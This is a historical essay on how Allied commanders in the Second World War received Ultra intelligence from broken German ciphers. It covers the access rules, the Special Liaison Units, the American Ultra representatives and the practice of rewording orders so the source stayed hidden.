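# Acting on Ultra: how Allied commanders in the Second World War followed intelligence whose source was hidden from them

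## What Ultra was and how it reached commanders

Ultra was the codename that Britain, and later the United States, used in the Second World War for intelligence obtained by breaking the enemy's high-grade ciphers. Most of it came from German radio messages. From 1941 Allied commanders learned from it where German divisions were, what supplies they lacked and sometimes what orders they had. Few of the people who acted on it knew that it came from broken ciphers. The Allies told only a small number of senior officers, usually no lower than the commander of an army and a few of his staff. The corps, divisions, convoy escorts and aircrews below them received orders and warnings based on Ultra that did not mention the source.

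Historians now apply the word "Ultra" to the whole effort, which is a little anachronistic for the early years. According to the American historian Harold Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, it began as a British naval security marking and came into general use only in 1944.

### The machine and the codebreakers

The best known of the ciphers came from Enigma, a portable, battery-powered machine that looked something like a typewriter. Jack Copeland explains in *Enigma* how it worked. When an operator pressed a letter key, one of twenty-six bulbs lit up to show the letter that replaced it. The current ran from key to bulb through a plug-board and a set of wheels, and every key press turned at least one wheel, which changed the wiring. An operator who pressed O eight times might see Q, M, P, W, A, J, Y and R. The substitution also worked backwards, so if O gave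 Q at some setting, Q gave O at the same setting. The receiving operator therefore set up an identical machine in the same way, typed in the scrambled letters and read off the original.

Enigma's security depended on its settings, because a captured machine was of little use without the setting for that day. A three-wheel Enigma had more than a thousand million million possible settings. Each group of users had its own printed tables, which gave a new setting for each day. The British called such a group a "key" and gave each one a name, such as Red for a German air force key.

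Codebreakers worked to find these settings at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London. Britain's codebreaking organisation, the Government Code and Cypher School, moved there in August 1939. Polish codebreakers had read Enigma before the war, and in July 1939 they gave the British the wiring of the wheels. Alan Turing, Gordon Welchman and the engineer Harold Keen then designed the British "bombes", machines that helped the staff find the settings. By 1942, Copeland reports, Bletchley was deciphering about 39,000 Enigma messages a month. Its staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by the start of 1944, according to History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra*. Bletchley also broke an Italian machine cipher and the more complex German ciphers for teleprinter traffic, which it nicknamed Fish. Ultra covered all of these.

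### The path of one message

Suppose a German headquarters wants to report its strength. The Enigma operator types the report, an assistant writes down the letters that light up, and a radio operator sends them in Morse, with the call-signs of sender and receiver in front. In Britain an intercept operator copies the Morse by ear. In *The Birth of SIGINT in Bletchley Park*, Tony Sale, the first curator of the Bletchley Park museum, stresses that this job took skill, because the codebreakers' methods needed complete accuracy in the first few groups of letters. The intercept then goes to Bletchley by teleprinter or motorcycle.

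At Bletchley, a section called Hut 6 worked out the day's Enigma settings, deciphered each message and passed the decrypt to Hut 3. The US Army detachment there described Hut 3's routine in a technical history, available online as Codes and Ciphers' *American 6813 Division History October 1945* (1945). A watch on duty day and night sorted the decrypts by urgency, repaired garbled German and translated it, and one senior member answered for the accuracy of every translation. A military, naval or air adviser then drafted a signal to the command concerned. The advisers relied on card indexes built up over years, because a reference that meant nothing alone could become clear beside a message from months earlier. Deutsch reports that the staff periodically photographed the cards and buried the copies under the Bodleian Library in Oxford, in case an air raid destroyed the originals.

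Hut 3 also changed the wording of its signals so that they never mentioned a message or a radio. They referred instead to a "source" who had seen a document, or who believed that it came from Army Group G. The Codes and Ciphers history says that this could seem infantile, but that it kept the truth from all but a very few.

The signal went out in its own cipher to a Special Liaison Unit (SLU), a small detachment at the receiving headquarters. The SLU deciphered it, showed it to the officers entitled to read it, then took back the single copy and destroyed it. The commander weighed the contents with the other information he had and gave orders. For naval decrypts, Bletchley's naval section instead teleprinted translations to the Operational Intelligence Centre in the Admiralty, the navy's headquarters in London, according to *Admiralty*, the National Archives' catalogue entry for the surviving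 teleprints.

Commanders nearer the front had another kind of signals intelligence, usually known as Y. Small Allied teams, often working from trucks, listened to battlefield radio and broke the simpler pencil-and-paper ciphers that front-line units used. David Hatch, in *Overlooked, Forgotten, Misunderstood*, writes that Ultra went to army level and sometimes to corps, while this tactical material usually went to corps and below. (The British also used "Y" for the interception service as a whole, including the stations that copied Enigma traffic.)

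### What Ultra could not contain

Ultra covered only messages that the enemy sent by radio, in a cipher that Bletchley could read at the time. Nobody in Britain intercepted messages that the Germans sent by land-line, which left a large gap. Harry Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, notes that German forces in western Europe used land-lines until the end of 1943, so the planners of the Normandy invasion had no Ultra about them. The Allies doubled the length of the invasion front in January 1944 because of evidence from the resistance, agents, captured documents and air photographs.

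Radio silence could have the same effect. The Germans kept off the radio while assembling for their Ardennes offensive of December 1944, and Hatch concludes that neither Ultra nor Y gave any warning. Hinsley thinks the Allies might have avoided that setback if they had considered Ultra more carefully. The two may disagree less than they seem to, since decrypts that contain no order to attack can still contain clues from which someone might have guessed that an attack was coming.

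Ultra could also be late or incomplete. Deutsch cites a message from 26 October 1939 whose setting the codebreakers did not find until 17 January 1940. During the battle of Gazala in Libya, in May and June 1942, German army decrypts arrived at least a week late until the fighting was half over. Ultra showed that the 21st Panzer Division had moved to the Caen area in mid-May 1944, but no source gave its exact position. Hinsley calls this gap the decisive factor in the Allied failure to take Caen in the first two days of the invasion.

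Even a prompt and complete decrypt showed only what the Germans had written, and they did not always act accordingly. Early in 1941 General Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, knew from Ultra that Rommel had orders not to start an offensive before May, but Rommel attacked in March. Deutsch quotes the German naval historian Jürgen Rohwer as saying that the Allies knew "only something and this was not all the time but part of the time".

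### How access grew, 1940 to 1945

Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, dates the regular reading of Enigma there to the spring of 1940. Yet in his view Ultra contributed nothing until the spring of 1941, eighteen months after the war began. In that first year the decrypts came from one key that the Germans used in the Norwegian campaign and two air force keys. The British had plenty of decrypts but lacked the secure communications and the expertise to use them.

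Deutsch, writing in 1977, gave Ultra more credit. He thought its influence was measurable from the late summer of 1940 and could plausibly have helped decide the Battle of Britain. Hinsley finds no substance in such claims. His later verdict deserves more weight because he had studied the documents, and Deutsch had himself advised caution until they appeared.

The first clear successes came in 1941. At the end of March, a few timely decrypts made the British naval victory at Matapan, off Greece, possible. In June, Bletchley began to read naval Enigma with little delay, and the Admiralty used the decrypts to steer Atlantic convoys around U-boat patrols. At the end of that month, Bletchley broke the Italian cipher for Mediterranean shipping, and monthly decrypts from this source rose from 600 in July 1941 to 4,000 in July 1942. In September 1941, it broke German army keys in North Africa. But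 it could no longer read the army keys from early December, or the U-boats' traffic from the end of January 1942.

The lasting change in the desert came in June 1942, when Bletchley began to read both army keys with an average delay of 24 hours. Hinsley judges that from then on the Middle East commands had more timely intelligence, about more of the enemy's activities, than any force in any other land campaign of the war. But they did not learn how to handle it in time to save the port of Tobruk. Bletchley broke the new U-boat key in December.

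In May 1943 Bletchley began regularly reading messages on the teleprinter link between Berlin and Kesselring, the German commander in Italy. Most Enigma traffic passed at army level and below, whereas the teleprinter ciphers carried assessments, orders and statements of intention between Berlin and its senior commanders. Bletchley broke the equivalent link to von Rundstedt, the commander in the west, in March 1944. By the time the invasion fleet sailed for Normandy, the Allied estimate of the 58 German divisions in the west contained only two errors that mattered to the operation.

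The volume of Ultra grew greatly from 18 June 1944 and stayed high to the end of the war, because the Germans had lost their landlines on every front and had to use radio. Hinsley thinks Ultra was never as valuable again. He rejects the idea that it won the war, but argues that without it the Normandy landings might have had to wait until 1946. He acknowledges that this is counterfactual history, and others put Ultra's value lower. Deutsch quotes the codebreaking historian David Kahn, who ranked intelligence as a secondary factor behind manpower and industry.

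### Why one careless action could end it

Bletchley's access to Enigma depended on German mistakes in using the machine. Sale writes that the codebreakers knew this from their first wartime success, in January 1940, and knew that a few changes of procedure could shut them out. Because the German army, navy and air force all used Enigma, an officer in Tunisia who repeated the wording of a decrypt over the radio might prompt the Germans to tighten procedure everywhere, and the Allies would lose intelligence about the Atlantic and France as well.

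The loss of the U-boats' traffic in 1942 showed some of the harm that losing Ultra could do. The German navy had introduced a new key for its submarines at sea, unaware that this stopped the British from reading their messages, and Bletchley needed until December to break it. A leak did not cause that change, but the Germans did lose a source of their own through one careless signal. Their naval codebreakers had read British ciphers for years while the Royal Navy ignored the signs. Then the U-boat command sent its submarines information in a form that revealed it came from decrypted British messages. Bletchley read the signal, and the British replaced their ciphers.

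German experts assumed that an enemy would need years to find a single Enigma setting, and their confidence gave the Allies some margin for error. Nobody at Bletchley could know how much. German security measures, in the words of the Codes and Ciphers history, "perennially threatened to dry up" the source.

### Recipients and everyone else

The Allies restricted knowledge of Ultra's source. A recipient was an officer who had been formally told of the source ("indoctrinated", in the wartime term) and cleared to see Ultra. Everyone else, including most generals below army level, was a non-recipient. An Anglo-American agreement of 17 May 1943, reproduced in F. W. Hilles's *The Origin and Development of 3-US*, provided for special British units to pass Ultra to commanders-in-chief in the field.

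Hiding a source is different from hiding reasons. An intelligence officer who reads that a panzer division has moved to Caen can still reason about the report when its origin is disguised, compare it with air photographs and prisoners' statements, and notice if it stops making sense. An officer who receives only an order to hold a certain road by nightfall has no report to check, and can judge only whether headquarters is usually right.

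Troops at the front sometimes depended on Ultra, whether or not their own commanders could see it. Hatch argues that commanders near the front did not really need it, because it seldom dealt with the few miles ahead of them, and this is fair as a description of ordinary days. But on 12 June 1944 decrypts warned First US Army of a German counter-attack south-west of Carentan, in Normandy, and the Americans beat it off. Two days earlier decrypts had located the headquarters of the German armoured striking force, and aircraft destroyed it the same day. The pilots needed only a target and a map reference. In both cases the reasons for the orders were withheld from those who carried them out, but an officer higher up knew the reasons and could check whether they still held.

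### A secret that lasted until the 1970s

The Allies kept Ultra secret long after the war. Deutsch gives several motives, including a fear that the defeated countries would use Ultra as an alibi and a wish to keep the techniques from the Soviet Union. A French intelligence officer, Gustave Bertrand, published an account in 1973 that few people in Britain or America noticed. In 1974 F. W. Winterbotham, who had run the distribution of Ultra, published *The Ultra Secret*, which made the secret known around the world. The Ministry of Defence began to transfer the Ultra signal files to the National Archives in 1977.

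Memoirs and standard histories from before that time therefore describe what commanders did but leave out part of why they did it. Some of their writers also mistook for fact the false cover stories that protected Ultra during the war. The first revelations also need to be read with care, because Winterbotham wrote from memory and, in Deutsch's judgement, exaggerated.

The records that opened later show what Bletchley sent and when it arrived, and orders and battle reports show what happened next. But the SLUs destroyed their copies, the files of armies and army groups contained no Ultra, and Hinsley notes that there are few contemporary accounts of what commanders thought of the material. Evidence about their trust in it comes largely from what they and their staffs remembered, often decades afterwards. Deutsch adds that when a commander had both a decrypt and an air reconnaissance report,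 a historian may be unable to tell whether the flight influenced the decision or only supplied a believable excuse for it.

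## Deciding who may know the source

On 15 March 1944 the US War Department issued regulations, agreed with the British, that put both countries' recipients of Ultra in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East under the same rules. These regulations made Ultra the only codeword for "Special Intelligence", the official name for what codebreakers got from high-grade ciphers, and cancelled several older codewords. A second set, dated 10 July 1944, covered the Pacific and Asia. The first set survives as an appendix to a postwar study of communications intelligence (COMINT) by the United States Communications Intelligence Board (USCIB), *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*. The second is the War Department's *Regulations for Maintaining the Security of Special Intelligence* (1944).

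### The list of posts

In Europe, an officer could be told the source only if he had an "absolute need to know" to do his job, and the regulations named the posts that met this test. Under both sets of rules, the lowest level at which officers could be told was normally the army, which was made up of corps, each made up of divisions.

| | Europe, North Africa and Middle East | Pacific and Asia |
|---|---|---|
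| Lowest level with regular access | Army headquarters | Army headquarters |
| Posts at that level | Commander, chief of staff, senior intelligence officer, senior operations officer; the air force commander and his chief of staff | Commander and chief of staff, with their deputies; senior intelligence officer, senior operations officer |
| Posts added at army group and above | Senior planning officer and some intelligence specialists | Senior planning, signal and signal intelligence officers |
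| Exception for forces operating independently | A corps or task force | Any force down to a division, if its headquarters was physically secure |

An army headquarters could read Ultra and turn it into orders for its corps, worded to hide the source. A corps fighting on its own had nobody above it to do this, so an exception allowed its commander, chief of staff and two senior staff officers to receive Ultra themselves. The Pacific rules allowed Ultra to go to lower levels of command, presumably because small forces there more often fought alone, but USCIB found no case in the records of Ultra going to a division. The navies had their own arrangements, and the Admiralty kept its separate service because it was neither possible nor desirable to put an SLU on every admiral's staff.

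Corps headquarters did receive some codebreaking intelligence, because the European rules let every intelligence officer at a corps see Y. But as a precaution, Eisenhower's headquarters allowed American armies to send their corps decrypts from medium-grade ciphers only in paraphrase.

Army commanders could also ask for staff officers to be added to the lists, a provision that USCIB called a loophole. The US Third Army used it to add its executive officer and the assistant head of its intelligence section, and Ninth Air Force headquarters added four officers.

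### Joining and leaving

The War Department stated in the Pacific regulations that no officer could claim Ultra "solely by reason of the post which he holds". When a new man took over a listed post, the commander who appointed him had to guarantee personally that he was reliable. To add anyone else, the commander had to apply to London or Washington through the SLU, on Ultra's own channels, and give his reasons.

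The new recipient then had a briefing, usually from the senior SLU officer, who explained what the source was. He read the regulations and signed a form. In Europe he declared that he understood the penalties for breaking the secrecy laws during and after the war. From then on he could discuss Ultra only with people he knew to be recipients. The SLU kept a list of recipients and sent every change to London or Washington.

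The regulations were sent only on Ultra channels, and only recipients could read them, so a divisional commander who was not on the list of recipients could not find out that it existed or what he would have to show to get on it.

An officer who left his post lost his access at once and signed a second undertaking. The regulations called it highly undesirable to move him to a job where the enemy might capture him. Headquarters below army group could not keep original messages. The SLU logged each copy and normally destroyed it as soon as the commander had acted on it, and commanders nearer the enemy could hold it for fewer hours. Recipients could not take messages out of their headquarters. The Pacific rules also called for a room used only for Ultra, which non-recipients could not enter.

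### The units and the American representatives

In Europe the SLUs were largely British, though some Americans served in them and a few commanded them. They took their orders from a central unit at Eisenhower's headquarters rather than from the generals they served, so they could refuse a general who wanted to keep a message. Some of their security rules slowed their work, however. SLUs with armies had to use one-time pads (sheets of random key that the operator uses once and destroys), while those at higher headquarters had cipher machines. The British had introduced this rule in North Africa, where the enemy might overrun an army headquarters. By 1944 that danger had mostly passed, and on several occasions army group headquarters, which had machines, were as far forward as the armies. A machine station could handle at least three times as much traffic as a pad station with the same number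 of people, and its messages arrived with fewer errors.

These figures come from a 1945 synthesis of reports by the Ultra representatives, American officers who had worked with the SLUs. The synthesis is now among the records of the US National Security Agency (NSA). The idea for the representatives went back to the Anglo-American agreement of May 1943. Hilles records that, under this agreement, an American trained at Bletchley would join the British unit where an American was commander-in-chief, partly to sort out "differences in language". A year later George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, turned this into a general system. In *Letter from G.C. Marshall to General Eisenhower* (1944), he promised at least one such officer to every American field command that received Ultra. The representative would evaluate the material, present it to the commander and the other recipients, help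 combine it with intelligence from other sources, and advise on how to use it without endangering the source.

About 28 men did this work in Europe, and only two of them were regular army officers. Former lawyers were by far the largest group, and the others included teachers, reporters, an engineer and a corporate executive. The War Department's Special Branch, the Washington office that handled this material, chose most of the men after interviews and long investigations, and paid little attention to the army's own personnel classifications. The NSA synthesis puts intellect, quick perception and diplomacy first among the qualities they needed, the last because they had to tell generals what they could not do with a message.

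The representatives disagreed about whether this had been the right way to choose them. Some were satisfied. One wished he had known more about the enemy's order of battle (which units the enemy had and where they were) and thought some experience as a soldier would have helped. Another would have valued staff college or combat experience. Their training at Bletchley was also short. Hilles describes many inexperienced Americans arriving in Hut 3 in January 1944, and by mid-June his section had trained fourteen specialists for the field.

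His section, the American one in Hut 3, also settled most questions about who at American commands should have access and what to do when someone broke the rules. The British dealt with their own cases from an office in London. So people in Buckinghamshire decided on access for an American staff officer in France, and they relied on the representative to tell them what that officer did.

British commands had no representatives, and their ordinary intelligence staff processed Ultra along with everything else. The synthesis does not say which system was better, but the representatives' reports contain arguments for both. Representatives were only on loan to the command, which made it easier to enforce security on senior officers, and those who worked beside an incompetent intelligence section were especially glad of the arrangement. But they worked seven days a week, generally with no one to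 relieve them, and could lose touch with what the other sources were producing. At least one thought that a future army should put the representative fully inside the intelligence section. The synthesis tends to agree that treating Ultra as a separate profession would hold intelligence back. The evidence is one-sided, because it comes from the representatives themselves and there are no British reports to compare it with, but their doubts about the system carry more weight because they went against their own interests.

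### Keeping the circle small

The argument for a short list was that a leak on one front could deprive the Allies of Ultra on every front. A commander who wanted one more recipient would get all the benefit but bear only a small part of the risk, which is a good reason for leaving the decision to London or Washington.

The British also had intense fears about lax American security, according to Robarge (2023) in *The Soldier-Statesman in the Secret World*, his history of Marshall's dealings with intelligence. These fears had some basis. On 7 June 1942, just after the US Navy had won the battle of Midway with the help of decrypts, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the navy had known the Japanese plan in advance. In January 1943 Marshall conceded to the senior British liaison officer in Washington that sharing Ultra more widely with American army intelligence meant "increased hazard", and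 accepted that the British should release no more detail for the time being.

Senior officers could also be indiscreet. In April 1943 American fighters used decrypts to find and shoot down the aircraft of Admiral Yamamoto, who had planned the attack on Pearl Harbor. A few weeks later Major General Alexander Patch talked about the operation at a lunch in Washington. Patch replied to Marshall that people throughout the South Pacific already knew about the use of decrypts, and that he had not realised absolute secrecy was still needed. Marshall told the navy's commander, Admiral King, that punishing a corps commander would draw publicity and make matters worse, while punishing him quietly would deter nobody. Patch kept his career and in 1944 commanded the army that invaded southern France, a post that put him on the list of Ultra recipients. The episode supports keeping the list short, but it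 also shows that the Allies could not easily impose the signed form's penalties on a senior officer without drawing attention to the secret.

### The cost of keeping it too small

The best-known criticism of secrecy about decrypts concerned Magic, the American name for decrypts of Japanese diplomatic messages. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the army and navy showed Magic to very few people. A joint committee of Congress investigated the disaster after the war, and USCIB reprints some of its findings. The committee accepted that the secret was vital, but thought officials had come to regard breaking the codes as more important than the information in the messages. It called this a "rather specious premise". As a result, many policymakers in Washington did not know the most relevant intelligence about Japan.

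The committee suggested paraphrasing the messages, so that officials could have the contents without the source. Allied commands in Europe did much the same for people who were not cleared to receive Ultra. The committee also suggested trusting more people, since dozens of cryptographers, translators and clerks already knew the secret and senior officials deserved at least as much confidence. This is a fair point about Washington, but it applies less well to a general near the front. A translator in Washington might talk, but a general could also be captured or order an attack that gave the source away.

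The services had changed the arrangements Congress criticised long before it reported. They wrote specific regulations soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and by May 1943 these were practically the same as the British ones. But people who were allowed to see the material did not always receive it. In February 1944, Marshall learned that President Roosevelt rarely saw the army's summaries of Magic. A White House officer marked a few passages for Admiral Leahy, the president's chief of staff, and Leahy seldom passed the booklets on. Marshall wrote to Roosevelt and arranged to send them directly. A colonel in Special Branch remembered the president and his advisers reading the summaries avidly, but he may have been describing the months after that change.

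In the first years of the war, the British circulated decrypts to officials as reports from secret agents. John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, told USCIB that some of these officials guessed the truth and sometimes used the material improperly. Bletchley had no control over them. Officials who were told the source had at least heard the rules and signed them, so telling someone who had already guessed could make the secret safer.

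Marshall did something similar in September 1944. Word had reached the White House that an army officer had told the staff of Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, that Roosevelt's government knew of the Pearl Harbor attack beforehand. If Dewey campaigned on this, he might reveal the codebreaking, and Japanese diplomats were still using the same codes. Marshall secretly sent a colonel in civilian clothes with a letter for Dewey, without telling Roosevelt. Dewey suspected that Roosevelt was behind it and read only the beginning. The colonel returned with a second letter explaining how the decrypts were helping in Europe and the Pacific, and Dewey reluctantly agreed to drop the subject. Dewey held no post that entitled him to know the source, but he could do great damage, and Marshall judged that he would be less dangerous if he knew why silence mattered.

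### The wrong officers and the locked room

Inside a headquarters, the wrong officers were often on the list of those allowed to know about Ultra. Most representatives arrived to find that somebody had already indoctrinated a group of officers because of their titles, which in operational intelligence staffs were a poor guide to what a man did. According to the NSA synthesis, some recipients had little use for Ultra, while others who could have used it were not allowed to know. The representatives would most often have chosen the heads of targeting, order of battle and signals intelligence, who were best placed to compare Ultra with other evidence, but none of the three held a listed post at army level. The representatives proposed that in future only the commander and his head of intelligence should be indoctrinated at the start, and that the representative should recommend the rest after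 watching the staff at work.

This criticism is more useful than the general complaint that the circle was too small. An intelligence chief who was one of four recipients at an army headquarters also had a whole section to run. If the officer who kept the order of battle was not allowed to see Ultra, only the representative had time to compare it with other intelligence, and he worked alone.

Officers who had not been told about Ultra could see that something was going on. The representative had a private office that no one else could enter, often a guarded tent or a trailer, and the senior officers disappeared into it at about the same time each morning. Representatives went under titles such as "GAF Specialist" (for German Air Force), "Russian Liaison" or "Estimates and Appreciations Group". These titles did not satisfy everyone, and at several commands jealousy and hard feelings got in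 the way of the work. The synthesis suggests that much of this could have been avoided if the head of intelligence had told his section at the outset that a special kind of intelligence was arriving, that it did not concern them and that he forbade speculation. That may be so, though a good intelligence officer would find it hard to stop speculating.

A training course on signals intelligence for officers of the US First Army assumed that nobody in the audience was cleared for Ultra, according to a document released by the NSA. Several of the officers were cleared, or later would be, and they had to sit through lectures that presented lower-grade sources as all there was.

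### The French at Sixth Army Group

In the last months of the war the US Sixth Army Group commanded two armies on the southern part of the western front, the American Seventh and the French First. The regulations presumed that commands at this level had an absolute need for Ultra. The American army received it, but the French army never did, because Britain and the United States had an understanding, dating from early 1941, that neither would give such intelligence to a third country on its own initiative.

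The French had earlier shared in the secret. Before the war Gustave Bertrand, the French intelligence officer who later published the first account of it, told the British what the Polish codebreakers had discovered. He also received the results from the Red key until France fell in June 1940. After the defeat he promised that his people would not reveal French or British secrets, and USCIB concluded that they had apparently kept the promise. The French were therefore excluded in 1944 by nationality and agreement, and USCIB does not cite a French leak as a reason.

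French liaison officers worked in every section of the army group's headquarters. According to the American representative there, most presented no problem, since they did not attend the staff conferences and the Americans had little wish to confide in them. But one or two worked in the intelligence section, where they could see the locked room and the generals who visited it every day. The representative suspected that one French major had a fairly good idea of what was happening but was too polite to ask.

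USCIB concluded that the French had not been "particularly handicapped". They received better estimates from an army group that could read Ultra, and in urgent cases the representative would give them a roughly accurate version attributed to another source. American officers who knew the source were in reality guiding French operations. But the representative wrote that Ultra had rarely, if ever, directly benefited the French army's operations, and that its staff protested indignantly at the American estimates for about six months before they began to trust them.

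USCIB's claim that army commanders had an absolute need for Ultra is hard to reconcile with its finding that excluding the French worked. If the need was absolute, the French commander was fighting at a disadvantage. If he could manage well enough with the army group's estimates, the American beside him, who served under the same army group, could perhaps have managed too. Speed partly reconciles the two claims, since the Americans got urgent messages directly while the French had to wait for someone to invent a source. USCIB also had a reason to find that the exclusion had worked, because it was writing for a committee on whether foreign officers in NATO commands should see such intelligence. No French officer's view appears in the evidence.

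The First Tactical Air Force was a harder case because its American commander, General Royce, wanted French officers to be full members of a joint staff, not just attached to it. This ruled out an ordinary Ultra room. Royce and the representatives agreed that no Ultra would enter the building and that only Royce, his deputy and the head of intelligence would know of it. Each morning the three went to the army group's headquarters for a joint briefing. When an urgent message came in, someone walked over with it or fetched one of them. The representative spent at least half his time at the air force, posing as an assistant in the intelligence section, whose deputy head was French.

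The arrangement kept the secret, and he thought that few people in the building wondered about the morning trips, since they did not expect to know much about the army group's business. Americans kept complete control of the joint staff, and the French held minor jobs. In the representative's view, there were just enough French officers to keep Ultra out of the headquarters, but too few to be of any use to it.

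## Writing orders and warnings that do not reveal the source

The staff at Sixth Army Group could guide the French without showing them Ultra because someone who knew the source rewrote each message before passing it on. The European regulations of March 1944, which USCIB reprints, set out how armies should do the same for their own corps. Armies had to word an operational order so that an enemy who captured or intercepted it could not trace it back to a decrypt. The order could not give the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation, or name a ship known only from Ultra. If it went by radio, it had to go in a high-grade cipher. For the Pacific and Asia, the War Department also prohibited naming enemy units.

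A German could check the time and place given in an Allied order. The Germans expected the Allies to learn a good deal from patrols, aircraft and prisoners, so an order to prepare for an attack would not have surprised them. They might have been surprised, though, if the order said the attack would come at 04:30 at a particular crossroads and they had sent those details in cipher the night before.

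Officers briefing pilots had to apply a similar test, including only details that the operation depended on and that the Allies might have obtained by other means, such as air reconnaissance. A staff could also put Ultra about the positions of German units into ordinary secret summaries once enough time had passed for the Germans to suppose that the Allies had found out in some other way. A division's map of the enemy could therefore show positions that had been correct but were out of date.

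Sometimes an order needed no disguise because it looked like all the others. USCIB describes a period when American aircraft were attacking villages a dozen miles behind the German front every day. If a decrypt showed a German division assembling in one of these villages, the staff added that village to the target list for the next formation to take off. The order gave an exact place, as did every other order that day. The staff did not mention the division to the pilots, who did not need to know about it to bomb the village.

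### Four examples from 1943

The 1944 regulations listed what an order had to leave out. On 15 May 1943, Eisenhower's Allied Force Headquarters in the Mediterranean had issued *Security of information derived from Field Intercept Sources*, which gave more practical advice on what to write instead. The advice covered Y, the interception of battlefield radio, rather than Ultra. The Germans knew that the Allies listened to their battlefield radio, but not which of their links and codes gave useful results. If they learned that the Allies had known exactly where one regiment was on a certain night in February, they would change the code that had given it away, and probably every code like it.

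As II US Corps moved on Bizerte in Tunisia, the Americans read a low-grade message that gave the time and place of a German attack on the 1st Division's sector. With little time left, they warned the regiment and battalions concerned over an insecure radio system. The attack failed, but the Germans then drastically revised their low-grade codes, which had been one of the Allies' main sources throughout the campaign.

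Allied Force Headquarters now told corps to send such information to divisions only in high-grade cipher or by a liaison officer. If it had to go further forward, to units without these ciphers, staffs were to disguise it as an order wherever possible. The headquarters also banned phrases such as "reliable source", because the Germans had learned what they meant, and gave four examples of alternative wording.

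| Message the Allies read | What the commander wants to pass on | What he sends |
|---|---|---|
| A German unit has put off its attack by two hours | Expect an attack at a given hour | Reconnaissance has found many enemy troops in the area. Be ready for an attack within three hours (or before noon, or before nightfall) |
| A unit will withdraw from height 123 at dusk | Stop it from withdrawing | Stay in close contact with the enemy on height 123, and attack if he seems to be leaving |
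| A battalion urgently wants ammunition, which may arrive late | The enemy there is in trouble, and a convoy may be on certain roads | No information, perhaps only an order to attack. For the convoy: prisoners say that convoys normally use these roads between certain hours |
| Battle groups from two armoured divisions appear to be working together on one flank | Expect more tanks than first thought | Air photographs show more tanks than estimated, probably nearer 70 than 50 |

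The officer warned of an attack within three hours does not know the exact hour, so he cannot rest his men until shortly before it. He also does not know that the Germans have already postponed once. If nothing happens, he cannot tell whether they have postponed again or his headquarters made a mistake. The vaguer warnings, "before noon" or "before nightfall", protect the source better but keep the troops on alert for longer.

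For height 123, the staff has turned a prediction into a condition. The officer on the spot does not know that the Germans will leave, or that they will do so at dusk, when they are hard to see. He may still catch them if he watches closely, but he has no reason to keep his reserve ready at dusk in particular.

The officer facing the battalion that is short of ammunition loses the most. His opponents are weak until their ammunition arrives. If he is told only to attack, he may spend that time on careful preparation, or break off at the first resistance from men who are about to run out of shells. The staff has also misled him about the convoy by describing one possible delivery as a regular one, so he might set an ambush on the same road the next night, when nothing is due.

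The warning about tanks gives the officer a figure that was not in the original. The Allies had inferred from several messages that two battle groups were working together, but he receives what looks like a count from photographs. He can sensibly bring up anti-tank guns, but he will probably trust the figure of 70 more than the evidence deserves, and he does not know which divisions he is facing.

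Allied Force Headquarters defended the practice by arguing that the source of a report "can only be a matter of interest" to anyone who does not have to evaluate it, and has no operational importance. This is reasonable for an officer who only needs to know what to do in the next hour, but less so for one who has to decide how long to keep believing a warning. A patrol reports what it has seen, whereas an intercepted order shows what the enemy intends, and the two can be wrong for different reasons. An officer who thinks that reconnaissance has seen German troops may send his own patrol to look. If it finds nothing because they have not yet assembled, he may dismiss a correct warning. The officers at corps who knew the source could correct him if they learned in time that he had dismissed it.

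### Correcting what non-recipients already believed

Ultra representatives could also influence non-recipients without telling them anything new. According to the NSA synthesis, they could not always "float" an item (circulate it under cover of another source), but they could usually keep an error from spreading. They read the summaries that non-recipients at army headquarters prepared for the corps, and removed or amended passages that Ultra showed to be wrong. This was very safe, because the Germans could not trace a deletion to a decrypt.

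The best example comes from the IX Tactical Air Command, which supported First US Army in Normandy. One of its wings captured a German fighter pilot, who told his interrogators that his unit was based near a town called Essay. The wing's intelligence officer, who was not an Ultra recipient, knew of no airfield at Essay but did know of one at Lessay, and recommended bombing Lessay at once. The command's Ultra representative remembered a decrypt that placed a fighter unit on landing grounds at Essay and Lonrai. He also knew from Ultra that the Germans had ploughed up Lessay and dug trenches across it. The command advised the wing not to bomb Lessay and sent aircraft to photograph the area the prisoner had described. The photographs showed airfields at Essay, at Lonrai and at Barville, which had not yet appeared in Ultra. The next day the Americans attacked all three.

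The prisoner had told the truth, so the representative could make sure that the staff read the evidence correctly without inventing anything. The photographs then gave the wing a sound reason of its own to act. Ultra could also miss what an ordinary source revealed, since nobody would have found Barville from decrypts alone.

Ninth Air Force used Ultra in much the same way to guide its Y staff. Direction finding, which locates a transmitter from the bearings that several stations take on its signal, could place a German air unit in a small area but could not distinguish between neighbouring airfields. Ultra identified the airfield, and the Y staff published it as an accurate "guess". When German jets began to operate, Y showed that ordinary fighters were always in the air at the same time, but not why. The staff knew from Ultra that the fighters were protecting the jets during take-off and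 landing, and issued this as a guess too. The representative's final report, which USCIB quotes, calls Ultra the "guide and censor" for Y.

He described only the benefits of this practice, but it also carried a risk. Readers of these guesses saw only the radio evidence, and the guesses were right more often than that evidence could explain. An officer at a lower headquarters might well conclude that his Y staff was unusually skilled, and trust them just as much on a day when they had no decrypt to guide them.

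### Two versions of the same estimate

When a subordinate command needed a full account of the enemy, correcting other people's papers was not enough. One representative, whose army served for a time under the British 21st Army Group, wrote annexes to the army's regular reports. According to the NSA synthesis, he reviewed the German position using information from other sources that he knew to be correct, then filled the gaps with Ultra presented as speculation or reasoning. He thought the informal notes the British used suited this better than the forms in American manuals. At Seventh US Army, another officer wrote the estimates, and the head of intelligence worked Ultra into them in conversation.

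Before each operation, the staff of First Allied Airborne Army, which planned parachute and glider landings, had to estimate how the German air force would react and how many aircraft of which types it could use. According to the account of the army's representative, reproduced by USCIB, the staff wrote two versions. One, for the general staff, relied entirely on Ultra. The other, for corps commanders and divisional intelligence officers, stated the conclusions in general, "open" terms. The planners and the men who had to jump could therefore work from the same picture. But a divisional intelligence officer could not tell which conclusions rested on decrypts and which on opinion, because all were written in the same general language.

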